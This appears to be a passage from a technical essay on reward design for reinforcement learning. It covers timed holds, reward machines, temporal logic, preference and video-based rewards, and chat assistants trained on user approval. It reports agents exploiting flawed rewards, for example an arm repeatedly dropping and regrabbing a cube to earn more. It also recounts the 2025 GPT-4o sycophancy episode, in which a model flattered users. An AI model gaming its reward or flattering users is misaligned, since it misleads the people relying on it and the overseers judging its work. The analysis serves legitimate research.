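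Testing for stillness is a simpler substitute for checking that the arm holds the goal over time. In the PickCube task from *ManiSkill3* (2024), a later version of the simulator, the arm has to hold a cube still at a target position. Speed is measured at a single moment, but a cube that is motionless in a gripper will probably be in the same place a second later. Meser and colleagues' balance terms for the humanoid worked in a similar way. Policies given the cube's exact position in PickCube reached a success rate near 100% after about a minute of training.

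### Forty touches and one hold

These rules only grade a finished policy. If the designer trains the arm with a bonus of 1 for every step the cube is above the 3 cm line, forty separate one-step touches earn the same 40 points as one 40-step hold. Such touches are physically possible, because a cube tossed 3.3 cm into the air is above the line for about 0.05 seconds, or one step, and lands 0.16 seconds after it left the table. Forty tosses take about 6.6 seconds, which fits into the episode.

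An arm that can hold the cube securely still earns the most by holding it for as long as possible, so this bonus may work well enough in practice. But it fails if the designer also ends the episode when the task is complete, because the arm can then earn more by never finishing. Suppose the arm has 120 steps left when it first lifts the cube. If it holds the cube for 40 steps, the episode ends and it has earned 40. If it drops the cube after 39 steps, takes 3 steps to pick it up again and repeats this until time runs out, it earns 114.

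The designer could try another reward that depends only on the latest step, such as one that takes away 38 points whenever the cube leaves the table and gives 1 point for every further step it stays up. A hold of n steps then earns n − 39, so a 40-step hold earns 1, a 39-step hold earns 0, and forty one-step touches lose 1,520. But an arm that drops the cube after one step and then completes a 40-step hold ends on −37, which is less than the 0 it would get for leaving the cube on the table.

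In fact, no reward of this kind can rank every successful run above every failed one. Consider three runs of the same length, each with two holds separated by the same brief drop:

- 39 steps, drop, 39 steps
- 40 steps, drop, 38 steps
- 38 steps, drop, 40 steps

The first run fails and the other two succeed. If the arm moves in the same way each time, all three runs contain the same steps in a different order, so their undiscounted totals are equal whatever the reward. With discounting, one of the successful runs scores below the failed run. If the drop lowers the total, it lowers it more when it comes earlier, so the 38-and-40 run scores below the failed run. If the drop raises the total, it raises it less when it comes later, so the 40-and-38 run scores below the failed run.

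### What rewards on the current state can express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied this limit in general in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They considered rewards that depend only on the current state, action and next state. A designer might define a task by listing acceptable policies, ranking policies, or ranking whole runs, as in the cube example. Abel and colleagues proved that each of these methods can define tasks that no such reward can express.

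One example is an agent on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies are always up, always down, always left and always right. If the state is only the agent's position, no reward makes all four better than every other policy.

A smaller example with two states and two actions shows why. An agent alternates between two rooms, each with a red and a green button, and should press a different colour in each room. Let R₁ be the reward for pressing red in room 1, G₂ the reward for pressing green in room 2, and so on.

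| Policy | Acceptable? | Reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| Red, then green | yes | R₁ + G₂ |
| Green, then red | yes | G₁ + R₂ |
| Red both times | no | R₁ + R₂ |
| Green both times | no | G₁ + G₂ |

The two acceptable policies together earn R₁ + R₂ + G₁ + G₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. So the acceptable policies can't both earn more than both unacceptable ones. Discounting scales the rewards for each room but leaves the two sums equal.

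Abel and colleagues also found such cases when they generated random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward. For environments this simple, they also give an efficient algorithm that finds a reward or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete description of the environment, which a designer rarely has for a robot arm. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues offer counterexamples instead of exact conditions, and describes later work that supplies such conditions for particular kinds of task.

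The designer can get around this result by changing the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* makes clear that the restriction applies to rewards that use the same state as the environment's dynamics. If the state also includes the last button pressed, the designer can reward pressing the button of the other colour.

Abel and colleagues avoided rewards that depend on the full history partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly. Even if we record only whether the cube was up or down at each step, there are about a trillion possible histories of the last 40 steps. But the reward for a two-second hold depends only on how many consecutive steps the cube has been up.

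### A reward machine that counts to forty

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, describe a way to keep just this much history. A reward machine has a finite set of states, including a starting state. A separate program, the labelling function, identifies which events have happened at each step, such as "the agent has picked up the coffee". These events move the machine from state to state, and its current state determines how the agent is rewarded. The same interaction with the environment can therefore earn different rewards in different states, as *Counting Reward Automata* (2023) notes.

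In the simplest example, an agent must deliver coffee to an office. In the machine's first state, the agent earns nothing for reaching the office. Picking up coffee moves the machine to its second state, where reaching the office earns a reward of 1 and ends the task. For the cube, the machine needs only one event, "the cube is up", and its states are counts from 0 to 39.

| Count before the step | Is the cube up? | Count after the step | Reward |
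|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 38 | yes | one higher | 0 |
| 39 | yes | finished | 1 |
| any | no | 0 | 0 |

Forty separate touches earn no reward because each raises the count only to 1 before it returns to 0. Two 39-step holds also earn nothing, but a 40-step hold earns 1, even if earlier attempts failed. The machine stops at the first success, so the arm can't earn more by delaying or repeating it.

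A reward machine can't keep an unbounded count, such as the number of visits to a place, an example given by Toro Icarte and colleagues. It can count to a fixed target by using a separate state for each count, but the number of states it needs grows with the control rate. A two-second hold needs 100 states at 50 steps per second and 2,000 states at 1,000 steps per second.

To train the arm, the designer gives the learner a joint state that combines the environment's state (the arm and the cube) with the machine's state (the count). Including the count makes the reward depend only on the latest transition, rather than on earlier history. Any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then learn the task, and algorithms guaranteed to find the best policy keep that guarantee.

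The count changes how much an arm loses when it slips. With a discount factor of 0.99, the final reward is worth 1 to an arm about to complete its 40th step and 0.68 to one about to begin its first. With a discount factor of 0.9, as in several of Toro Icarte and colleagues' experiments, it is worth only 0.016 to the arm about to begin. A designer who wants long holds therefore still has to check how much the discount factor shrinks the final reward over the length of the hold.

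A related method, from *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026), counts a goal as reached only if the agent holds it. The paper starts from a method that models only how long the agent takes to first reach a goal. An agent trained that way gets there as fast as it can and has no reason to slow down or stay. The paper's version requires the agent to match a short sequence of goals on consecutive steps, so entering the goal region and leaving at once doesn't count.

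### When the only reward comes at the end

The obvious objection to the counter is that an untrained arm will almost never hold a cube for 40 steps, so it will almost never receive a reward. BIRD's researchers raise the same objection to rewards that only signal completion. Popov and colleagues found this problem in stacking, where their arm did not learn when it was rewarded only for stacked bricks.

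The machine partly solves this problem because its rules are known, so the learner can work out what would have happened from any other count. Suppose the arm lifts the cube for a single step. The learner records a move from 0 to 1 with no reward. It can also record that the same movement would have taken the count from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and so on, and that at a count of 39 it would have earned a reward of 1. Toro Icarte and colleagues call these counterfactual experiences. They give the learner an example of the reward from the arm's first successful lift, and it can then learn backwards from a count of 39 to a count of 0.

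They tested this on HalfCheetah, with a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points. By the end of training, learners that used counterfactual experiences averaged 9 laps in 1,000 steps. The same algorithm without those experiences did no better than random, even after 30 million steps and more than three days of computing.

They also tried splitting the task into stages and training a separate policy to finish each stage as quickly as possible. The robot completed only about 6 laps this way. It ran at full speed until it reached the turning point, overshot, and had to brake before coming back. With the better policy, it slowed down beforehand. The equivalent for an arm would be grabbing the cube too fast to keep hold of it.

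Counterfactual experiences take extra computing because every real step produces one for each state of the machine. The learner can process them in parallel. When one policy had to learn ten tasks in a simulated box of bouncing balls, training took 23 hours instead of 3.

They also can't help until the arm has lifted the cube at least once. One solution is to start some episodes partway through the task. Popov and colleagues started episodes at random points along successful runs by an earlier policy. Every agent then learned to stack the bricks within a million steps, or less than an hour on 16 simulated robots, with the same completion-only reward that had failed before. This requires a person or an earlier policy to have solved the task already.

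Another solution is to reward partial progress with potential-based shaping, using the count to set the potential. If the potential is the count divided by 40 and there is no discounting, the arm earns 0.025 for each held step, and if it slips after 30 steps, it loses the 0.75 it has earned. If it touches the goal for only one step, it earns 0.025 and then loses it. A complete hold still earns 1 in total, but the arm now gets some of that reward at every step.

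Toro Icarte and colleagues calculate potentials automatically by treating the reward machine as a small decision problem. This helped some of their learners in grid worlds but not in continuous environments. The shaping can also reward failure. In the coffee task, stepping on a decoration breaks it and ends the episode in failure, yet the shaping adds a reward of 0.9 or 1 for that step. This doesn't change the best policy, but it could easily mislead an agent early in training.

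### Writing the hold as a formula

Designers can also describe the task in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about when things are true. Let h be the height of the cube in centimetres. The two-second hold is

◇ □[0, 39] (h ≥ 3)

The diamond means "at some step", and the square means "throughout", here for that step and the next 39. Together they mean that the cube at some point stays at least 3 cm up for 40 consecutive steps.

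One way to get a reward from the formula is to have a program translate it into an automaton, then reward the agent when the automaton reaches an accepting state. The 40-count machine above is such an automaton for this formula. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe this approach as popular in earlier work, and suggest that designers could write tasks in whichever formal language they like and let software translate them into reward machines.

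The other way is to calculate how comfortably a run satisfies the formula, a number usually called its robustness or satisfaction margin. For each possible starting step, find the worst moment in the next 40 steps, then take the best of these results:

margin = max over t of [ min over k = 0, …, 39 of (h(t + k) − 3) ]

The run satisfies the formula if the margin is zero or more. The next table compares this with the cube's highest point and with the reward machine.

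| Behaviour | Highest point above 3 cm | Satisfaction margin | Machine's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forty tosses to 3.3 cm | 0.3 cm | −3 cm | 0 |
| One throw to 50 cm | 47 cm | −3 cm | 0 |
| 39 steps at 5 cm, one at 2.5 cm, 39 more at 5 cm | 2 cm | −0.5 cm | 0 |
| 40 steps at 5 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm | 1 |
| 40 steps at 20 cm | 17 cm | 17 cm | 1 |

The margin gives more information about a near miss than the machine's reward does. A hold that sagged by half a centimetre for one step scores −0.5, well above the tosses. But the margin doesn't measure how long a hold lasts. A 20-step hold scores −3, the same as leaving the cube on the table, because every 40-step window includes a moment when the cube is down. As an arm learned to hold for longer, its score would not improve until it had nearly succeeded.

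The margin also keeps rising with height, so using it as a reward would encourage the arm to lift the cube as high as it can reach. Capping the margin at, say, 2 cm would prevent that. Computing the margin takes more memory than keeping the counter, since the program has to store the last 39 heights instead of one number.

### Totals that aren't sums

The satisfaction margin combines a maximum and a minimum, and both lose information that a sum would keep. Tang and colleagues work out how to train agents on such totals directly, without adding anything to the state. Their method relies on totals that a program can calculate one reward at a time, starting from the end of the episode. If r is the reward at the current step, some of their rules are:

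- discounted sum: r + γ × (the sum of what follows)
- discounted maximum: the larger of r and γ × (the maximum of what follows)
- minimum: the smaller of r and the minimum of what follows
- mean: keep a running sum and a count, then divide

If r is 1 when the cube is up and 0 otherwise, several of these match the scoring rules above. An undiscounted maximum measures success at any step, and the mean is the fraction of steps on target. The minimum is always 0 because the cube starts on the table.

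None of them measures a hold, but their definition allows a total built from several numbers, so a measure of holding could be added. The program would keep two numbers, the length of the hold that begins at the current step and the longest hold found so far. The first rises by one if the cube is up and returns to zero if it's down.

Calculating the longest hold is easier than learning to achieve it. These numbers cover only future steps, but the best action can also depend on past ones. Suppose the arm must hold the cube for 40 steps and has 20 left. If it has already held the cube for 25, it should keep still for another 15. If it has held it for only 5, it can't finish in time and might as well put the cube down. The policy therefore still needs the number of steps held so far as an input.

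Tang and colleagues tested several ways of combining rewards on a simulated lunar lander. With the ordinary discounted sum, it landed smoothly. With a discounted maximum, it fired its engines aggressively to get one large reward and was more likely to land hard or crash. With the minimum, it descended cautiously. They also tried the sum minus the variance of the rewards, which penalises uneven rewards. The lander then stayed in the air until the mission ended, because any landing, good or bad, produces one very large reward or penalty, which raises the variance. A robot arm trained this way might never pick up the cube, since a cube that stays still gives steady rewards.

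Randomness also causes problems when the objective is the maximum reward. If an arm tosses a cube twice and each toss independently has a 50% chance of reaching the line, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%, but a method that takes the larger of the two expected rewards gets 0.5. A sum avoids this error because the expected sum of rewards equals the sum of the expected rewards. Tang and colleagues leave a full treatment of randomness to future work.

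Avoiding a larger state may still be worthwhile. On an investment task, their method averaged a Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 1.12, compared with 0.48 for Nägele and colleagues' approach, which adds a record of past rewards to the state. But the results varied so much between the five training runs that the comparison is weak.

### When the robot misreads the event

The counter depends on detecting correctly whether the cube is up. Toro Icarte and colleagues assume that event detectors work perfectly, which they say is unrealistic for many real problems. If a detector sometimes fails, it isn't clear which state the machine should move to next.

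A strict count is sensitive to small errors. Suppose that on 1% of steps a sensor wrongly reports that the cube is down. An arm that holds the cube perfectly for 40 steps then has only a 67% chance of getting credit. If the arm keeps holding, it will complete the count after about 50 steps on average, so the error adds about half a second. This delay is tolerable in a 150-step episode but not in a 45-step one.

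Real measurement errors often come in clusters, which makes them worse. The three-fingered robots used by Gürtler and colleagues act 50 times a second, but their cameras update the cube's position only 10 times a second, with a delay of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. One bad reading therefore affects five steps in a row. A late reading can also lead to the arm being rewarded for holding a cube it has already dropped.

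If the designer allows for errors by resetting the count only after several missed steps in a row, the original exploit returns. A tossed cube is up for about one step and down for two or three, so a machine that allows three missed steps in a row will accept forty tosses as a hold. Limiting the total number of misses is safer. A machine that allows two misses in the whole hold needs 120 states instead of 40, because it must track both the count and the misses so far, but the tosses fail almost at once.

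Counting how long an event lasts doesn't help if the event is badly defined. If "the cube is up" meant that the cube's original bottom face was at least 3 cm above the table, the arm could earn the reward by flipping the cube and waiting two seconds, without holding it up.

Some researchers learn the reward machine from data instead of writing it by hand. According to Toro Icarte and colleagues, all the methods available when they wrote needed a correct labelling function, and nobody knew how to learn the machine and the event detectors together. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) addresses unreliable labels.

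Even perfect labels may not determine how long the hold should be. If the successful examples all last at least 60 steps and the failures all last 10 or fewer, a machine that requires 11 steps fits the data as well as one that requires 40. A learner that is biased towards small machines would produce the 11-step one. To get a two-second hold, the designer would have to include failures that last just under two seconds.

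## Rewards learned from video clips and single images

A designer can write a reward machine for a two-second hold because a hold is easy to define precisely. Few people could define a backflip as precisely, though most would recognise one on video. Researchers can instead learn a reward from people's judgements, or use a model trained on images or video to score the behaviour.

### Choosing the better of two clips

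Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. Raters could also call a tie or say that they couldn't tell. A neural network then learned a reward r for each step, so that the clip with the higher total was the likelier choice:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(Σ r_A) / (exp(Σ r_A) + exp(Σ r_B))

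Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts r to make these probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. The agent learns from r with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and raters compare new clips as its behaviour changes.

A simulated Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. HalfCheetah learned to move forward on one leg from 800 comparisons. The researchers made the comparisons for both.

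Collecting new comparisons during training was important. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to endless rallies that repeated the same moves.

### Why a short clip can be enough

Clips this short can reward lunges if raters prefer whichever robot gets further. Of the two invented robots in the first section, one dives at 3 m/s for a second and then lies still, while the other walks at 0.5 m/s for ten seconds. In a 1.5-second clip, the diving robot covers 3 m and the walking robot covers 0.75 m, so raters would prefer the dive.

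Other clips correct this. Let d be the reward for a step of diving, w the reward for a step of walking, and 0 the reward for a step of lying still. A clip that begins 0.7 seconds into the dive shows 0.9 m of movement and still beats the walk, so 3d must exceed 15w. A clip that begins 0.8 seconds in shows only 0.6 m and loses, so 2d must be less than 15w. So d is between 5w and 7.5w. Over the full ten seconds, the dive earns more than the walk only if d is above 10w, or above about 8w with the discount factor of 0.995 that Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots, so the agent should walk.

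Single frames would show only that diving looks better than walking and walking looks better than lying still. That ordering fits d = 6w and d = 20w equally well. This may be partly why Christiano and colleagues found that they would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results with single frames.

### When the quality of a clip is not a sum

Raters judge a stretch of behaviour, but the fitted reward is still assigned step by step. Sums of these per-step rewards can represent some preferences that don't look like sums. For a robot arm reaching for a target, raters were told that being near for a while and then far was worse than staying at a middling distance. A reward of minus the squared distance, summed over the clip, produces that ranking.

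A reward computed from single images can't represent some behaviours. Suppose people want a robot to wave, and the reward is u when its arm is up and d when it is down. Over four steps, a wave with two steps up and two down earns 2u + 2d, while holding the arm up earns 4u and holding it down earns 4d. The wave's total is always halfway between the other two, so it can never exceed both.

The fit then depends on which clips the raters saw. Suppose nine comparisons in ten are between a wave and a lowered arm, the tenth is between a wave and a raised arm, and raters always choose the wave. The best fit makes u about 1.1 higher than d, so an agent trained on this reward holds its arm up and never waves.

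Adding the arm's speed to the input would fix this example, because the network could then reward movement. Knowing the speed wouldn't help if people wanted exactly two waves, since the first and third waves look the same at every step. Christiano and colleagues note that a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, could learn rewards that depend on the whole sequence.

### Learning what to remember

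Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, tried this with scores for whole runs instead of comparisons. Their network has to explain each run's score as

score = Σ R(s, a, h)

where s is the state, a is the action and h is a memory that the network updates at every step. It gets no scores for individual steps, so it has to work out both the reward and what to remember. A reward machine also stores a summary of the past, but there the designer usually chooses the summary.

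In one task, an agent earns reward in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, and the state gives only the agent's position. A network without memory predicted the runs' scores with a mean squared error of 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the best design overall. In the hardest task, a lunar lander had to rest on its pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

The agent receives h as part of its input, in addition to the reward, so it can tell whether it has the key. Predicting the total accurately was not enough to train the agent well. One design predicted the lander's scores best but divided them badly among the steps, and agents trained on it almost never hovered. Agents trained on the best design overall hovered reliably.

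A program generated all the scores from known rules. The researchers also knew that two numbers were enough memory for every task and set the size of h accordingly. A designer working with real people's judgements would have neither advantage.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, used real preferences, although the raters were again the researchers. They replaced the plain sum in the comparison formula with

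Σ w_t · r_t

Here r_t depends on the clip up to step t, and the weight w_t depends on the whole clip. The weights let an important moment, such as a robot flipping over, count for more than the steps around it. With 300 comparisons, Hopper learned a double backflip, which it failed to learn from a step-by-step reward.

The table gives average scores on existing benchmarks, where agents learned from recorded data.

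| Tasks | Step-by-step reward | Memory, equal weights | Memory, learned weights | Benchmark's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant robot in a maze | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| Hopper and Walker2d | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 | 84.4 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 | 78.6 |

Memory alone helped little in the mazes and lowered the arm's score. The learned weights may explain the rest of the gain, but the last two methods also used different kinds of network. The agent never receives the weights; it trains on r_t alone, and in these tests its policy had only the current state as input. The gain therefore probably came from a better estimate of what people liked at each step, not from the agent keeping track of the past.

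### Scoring each frame against a description

*Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) introduces VLM-RM, a method that saves the time people spend on comparisons by using no human judgements in training. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, to turn the current frame and a description such as "a humanoid robot kneeling" into lists of numbers. The reward at each step is the cosine similarity between the two lists, which is higher when the frame fits the description better.

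They tried eight poses with a simulated humanoid. It succeeded in every test at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of tests, but never crossed its arms or stood on one leg. They suspect that CLIP couldn't distinguish the arm poses from ordinary standing, and that the simulated robot's round feet made standing on one leg very hard or impossible.

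The reward was sensitive to how the scene looked. Kneeling succeeded in 36% of tests with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours and 100% with a better camera position as well. Only the largest of four CLIP models worked for kneeling, and the other three scored 0%.

### Why the humanoids fell over

A reader who watched the videos noticed that the humanoids usually fell over after reaching their poses, and asked whether the reward covered only one moment. The researchers replied that they rewarded every step and wanted the pose held throughout. They attributed the falls to the optimisation, because the CLIP reward typically dropped when a humanoid fell and a policy that stayed up would have received more reward.

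The drop does show that CLIP scored a fallen robot lower. If a stable pose and an unstable one score equally well while they last, no discount factor makes falling the better choice. But an unstable pose might match the description slightly better, and the agent could then prefer it. The discount factor was 0.95, which gives a horizon of 20 steps in a 100-step episode, so the agent gave little weight to a fall 50 steps away.

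Suppose a stable pose scores 0.08 more per step than lying on the floor, and an unstable one scores 0.10 more but ends in a fall after 50 steps.

| Pose | Extra reward over 100 steps | Discounted at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, held throughout | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Unstable, falls after 50 steps | 5.0 | 1.8 |

The stable pose earns more over the episode, and a graph of the unstable run would show the reward dropping at the fall, as the researchers described. The agent would still be right to choose the unstable pose, because training maximises the discounted return.

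They also reported in their reply that the humanoids fell less when training began with short episodes and lengthened them later. This wouldn't have changed which policy was best, so it supports their explanation by suggesting that the learner had been stuck. They left the technique out of the final experiments to show that standard algorithms were enough, and gave no figures for it.

Their answer is plausible, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is correct. Comparing the discounted returns of the two policies would test it, as it would for the diving walkers.

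The success rates don't show whether the robot held the pose throughout a run, because a run counted as a success if the robot held it for at least half of the steps. A robot that knelt for 50 steps and lay on the floor for 50 would pass. One of the researchers judged the runs, sorting each into one of five groups, from 0 to 100 steps in the pose.

### Recognising stages from single images

A description of the finished pose may also give little guidance on how to reach it. In *Subgoals as Compass*, Choi, Jeong and Han (2026) divided a task into ordered stages, gave CLIP a few example images of each, and rewarded later stages more. They tested this in a grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. With 20 stages and two images per stage, the agent learned to succeed almost every time within a million steps, whereas with only a description of the goal it learned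 nothing useful.

The same approach failed to teach a humanoid to stand up from the floor. Choi and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of exploring with such a complex body and to irrelevant poses that look like the right ones. Images of stages also don't show the direction of movement. A humanoid kneeling on its way up may look much the same as one kneeling on its way down.

### Scoring video instead of frames

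Running has the same problem as waving because the robot must alternate between poses. Luo and colleagues point out that a reward for matching an image to the word "running" encourages the robot to keep returning to whichever pose matches best. Their method, MVR, uses ViCLIP, a model that compares a video with a description.

MVR renders one run in nine as video, from one of four camera angles chosen at random. ViCLIP scores segments of 64 steps, or about 1.3 seconds for the humanoid. MVR then learns a score f for each state, so that a segment's average f predicts how it compares with other segments. It uses the same comparison formula as before, with ViCLIP in place of the raters. A second training term gives similar state scores to segments that look similar on video, which reduces the effect of the camera angle.

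The agent's reward is

task reward + w · average of log σ(f(s) − f(s′))

where s is the current state, s′ comes from the ten best-matching sequences so far, w is at most 0.5 and σ(x) is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The video part therefore raises the reward for states that score well against the robot's own best attempts.

Luo and colleagues write that the video part of the reward approaches zero once the robot matches those attempts, so the task reward guides learning from then on. But when f(s) equals f(s′), the video part is log σ(0), or about −0.69, and a higher f still increases the reward. With w at 0.5, the robot would lose about 0.35 per step, which could make falling early worthwhile in a task where a fall ends the episode and the robot isn't yet earning much reward.

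They tested MVR on nine HumanoidBench tasks, with three runs each. The next table gives average returns on five of them, out of a maximum of 1,000. Every method also received the task reward.

| Task | Task reward only | Image guidance | One video score per episode | MVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 648 | 15 | 501 | 749 |
| Slopes | 515 | 163 | 494 | 735 |
| Stairs | 283 | 45 | 211 | 209 |
| Stand | 577 | 729 | 850 | 919 |
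| Balance on a board | 257 | 654 | 216 | 300 |

Image guidance did badly on the moving tasks and well on the still ones, as expected from the argument about poses. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because the image method used a CLIP model the same size as one that scored 0% on kneeling in Rocamonde and colleagues' tests. Performance also fell when Luo and colleagues replaced video with images within MVR, which is better evidence that video helps.

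On ten robot-arm tasks, MVR succeeded in 54% of tests on average, compared with 51% for one video score per episode and 44% for the task reward alone. With five runs per task, the difference between 54% and 51% could easily be due to chance.

MVR still assigns each final score to a single state and averages these scores over a segment. Joint speeds in the state can help it distinguish running from holding a running pose, but it cannot count strides. The researchers also measured success on the humanoid tasks with HumanoidBench's own reward, which on the walking task can be high for a robot that hops backwards.

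The video part corrected one flaw in a task reward. In a sitting task, the robot earned a high task reward for leaning on the chair, perching on its edge or sitting on one of its legs. MVR scored these poses lower than stable sitting.

### What a clip leaves out

Raters can miss slow changes and delayed consequences in a short clip. In a 64-step segment, a robot walking at 0.4 m/s ends up only 13 cm behind one walking at 0.5 m/s. If a pose leads to a fall two seconds later, the clip may end before the fall. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only what they saw happen in the clip, so a rater who expected a fall was not supposed to penalise the robot for it. Longer clips gave more information per comparison but less per frame, so the researchers chose the shortest length at which raters no longer spent most of their time working out what was happening.

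Quick events can fall between frames when the frame rate is low. The video judge in BIRD received roughly one frame per second. At that rate, a slip lasting 0.15 seconds has a 15% chance of appearing in at least one frame.

The best camera angle depends on the task. With a single fixed camera, MVR's return on running ranged from 568 to 875. For sitting on a chair that could move, the two side views were the best fixed angles, probably because they showed the gap between robot and chair. Choosing among four views at random gave 757 for sitting, more than any fixed camera. It gave 749 for running, so a designer who knew the best angle for that task would have done better to use it.

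A model shown the right frames may not use their order. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) trained models to answer questions about videos. After training, one model's accuracy rose by 4.8 percentage points when it saw the frames in order and by 10.5 points when it saw no video. Both figures are uncertain because the test had only 105 questions, but much of the improvement may have come from guessing better from the questions' wording.

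### Noticing when progress is lost

A video judge should lower its score when a robot undoes its own work. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 automated judges on 1,117 videos of real robots in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). They labelled when the robot completed each part of a task and when it undid that part, then checked whether the judges' scores rose and fell at those times.

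None of the judges tracked setbacks reliably. The best balance of accuracy and coverage came from OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol when it viewed the frames in order. About 74% of the setbacks it reported were real, but it caught only 24% of those that occurred. In one video, a robot putting books away knocked over the shelf. Of the nine judges whose scores are shown for that video, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, and two ended with higher scores than before.

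Many of these judges learned from successful demonstrations, in which later frames nearly always show more progress, so a score that simply rises with time fits the videos well. Liang and colleagues note that such a score can also do well on a common test, which checks whether scores rise during a successful video. Some developers add reversed videos to teach their models about setbacks, but a dropped object doesn't look like a pick-up played backwards.

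The judges were better at rating finished attempts. The best of them gave the most complete attempt at a task the highest final score in at least three-quarters of cases. RoboReward, a model trained to grade robot videos, was good at selecting successful attempts but missed nearly all the setbacks. A designer could reasonably use such a model to choose among finished attempts, but an agent rewarded by it at every step might lose no reward for dropping an object it had picked up.

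Hiding the important part of the scene made nearly every judge less accurate, and none could signal that the evidence was insufficient. When the camera showed nothing of the task, most of the judges that compared two frames at a time still indicated progress. Extra cameras helped models that take each view as a separate input. For all five such models tested, a poor main view plus two others worked better than one good view alone.

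## Assistants and recommenders trained on immediate approval

Someone who rates a chat assistant's answer just after reading it can miss what happens when they act on it, just as someone who rates a two-second clip of a robot can miss the fall that comes after it. The rating is a momentary measure of how the answer looks. *Position* (2026), which calls for language models optimised for people's well-being, lists outcomes that may take days or weeks to appear, such as less regret, better relationships and steady progress towards a goal.

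Rewarding an assistant for immediate approval differs from rewarding the diving robot for speed in two ways. The robot's speeds add up to the distance it travels, so a designer can often repair a speed reward by lengthening the episode or raising the discount factor. Ratings don't add up to usefulness in the same way. If someone rates ten answers while choosing a television, all ten ratings come before the television arrives, and raising the discount factor can't help because nobody recorded a reward for how useful the answers turned out to be. The assistant can also get better ratings by making the user too optimistic, whereas the robot can't increase its speed by persuading anyone.

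Immediate ratings are least reliable for advice, but they work well enough when the user can check the answer right away, for instance by trying a formula in a spreadsheet.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the assistant's models, and withdrew it within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

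The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. Its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

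OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. In it, the company explained that it trains its models on several reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

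Harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose, for example, that the reward is a weighted average of the primary signal and user ratings. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.6 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

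If three changes each shift the weight by 0.1, any one of them leaves the honest answer ahead, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal the problem.

The combined model generally did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A flattering model can do well on these measures for the same reason it does well in training, so the A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal.

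Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when A/B test results look good.

We don't know how much the thumbs data contributed to the sycophancy. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and gave no results for a version trained without that signal. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. OpenAI still considered the signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

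In its first account, OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. It didn't say how it would measure this, and it didn't mention the idea in its second account.

### Rating advice after seeing the result

In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried delaying the rating until the judge had seen simulated consequences of the advice. They used simulation because waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones could be unethical.

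Their main experiment was a simulated shop. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and chooses between three products or buys nothing. The assistant can see each product's features, but the customer has to ask about them. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

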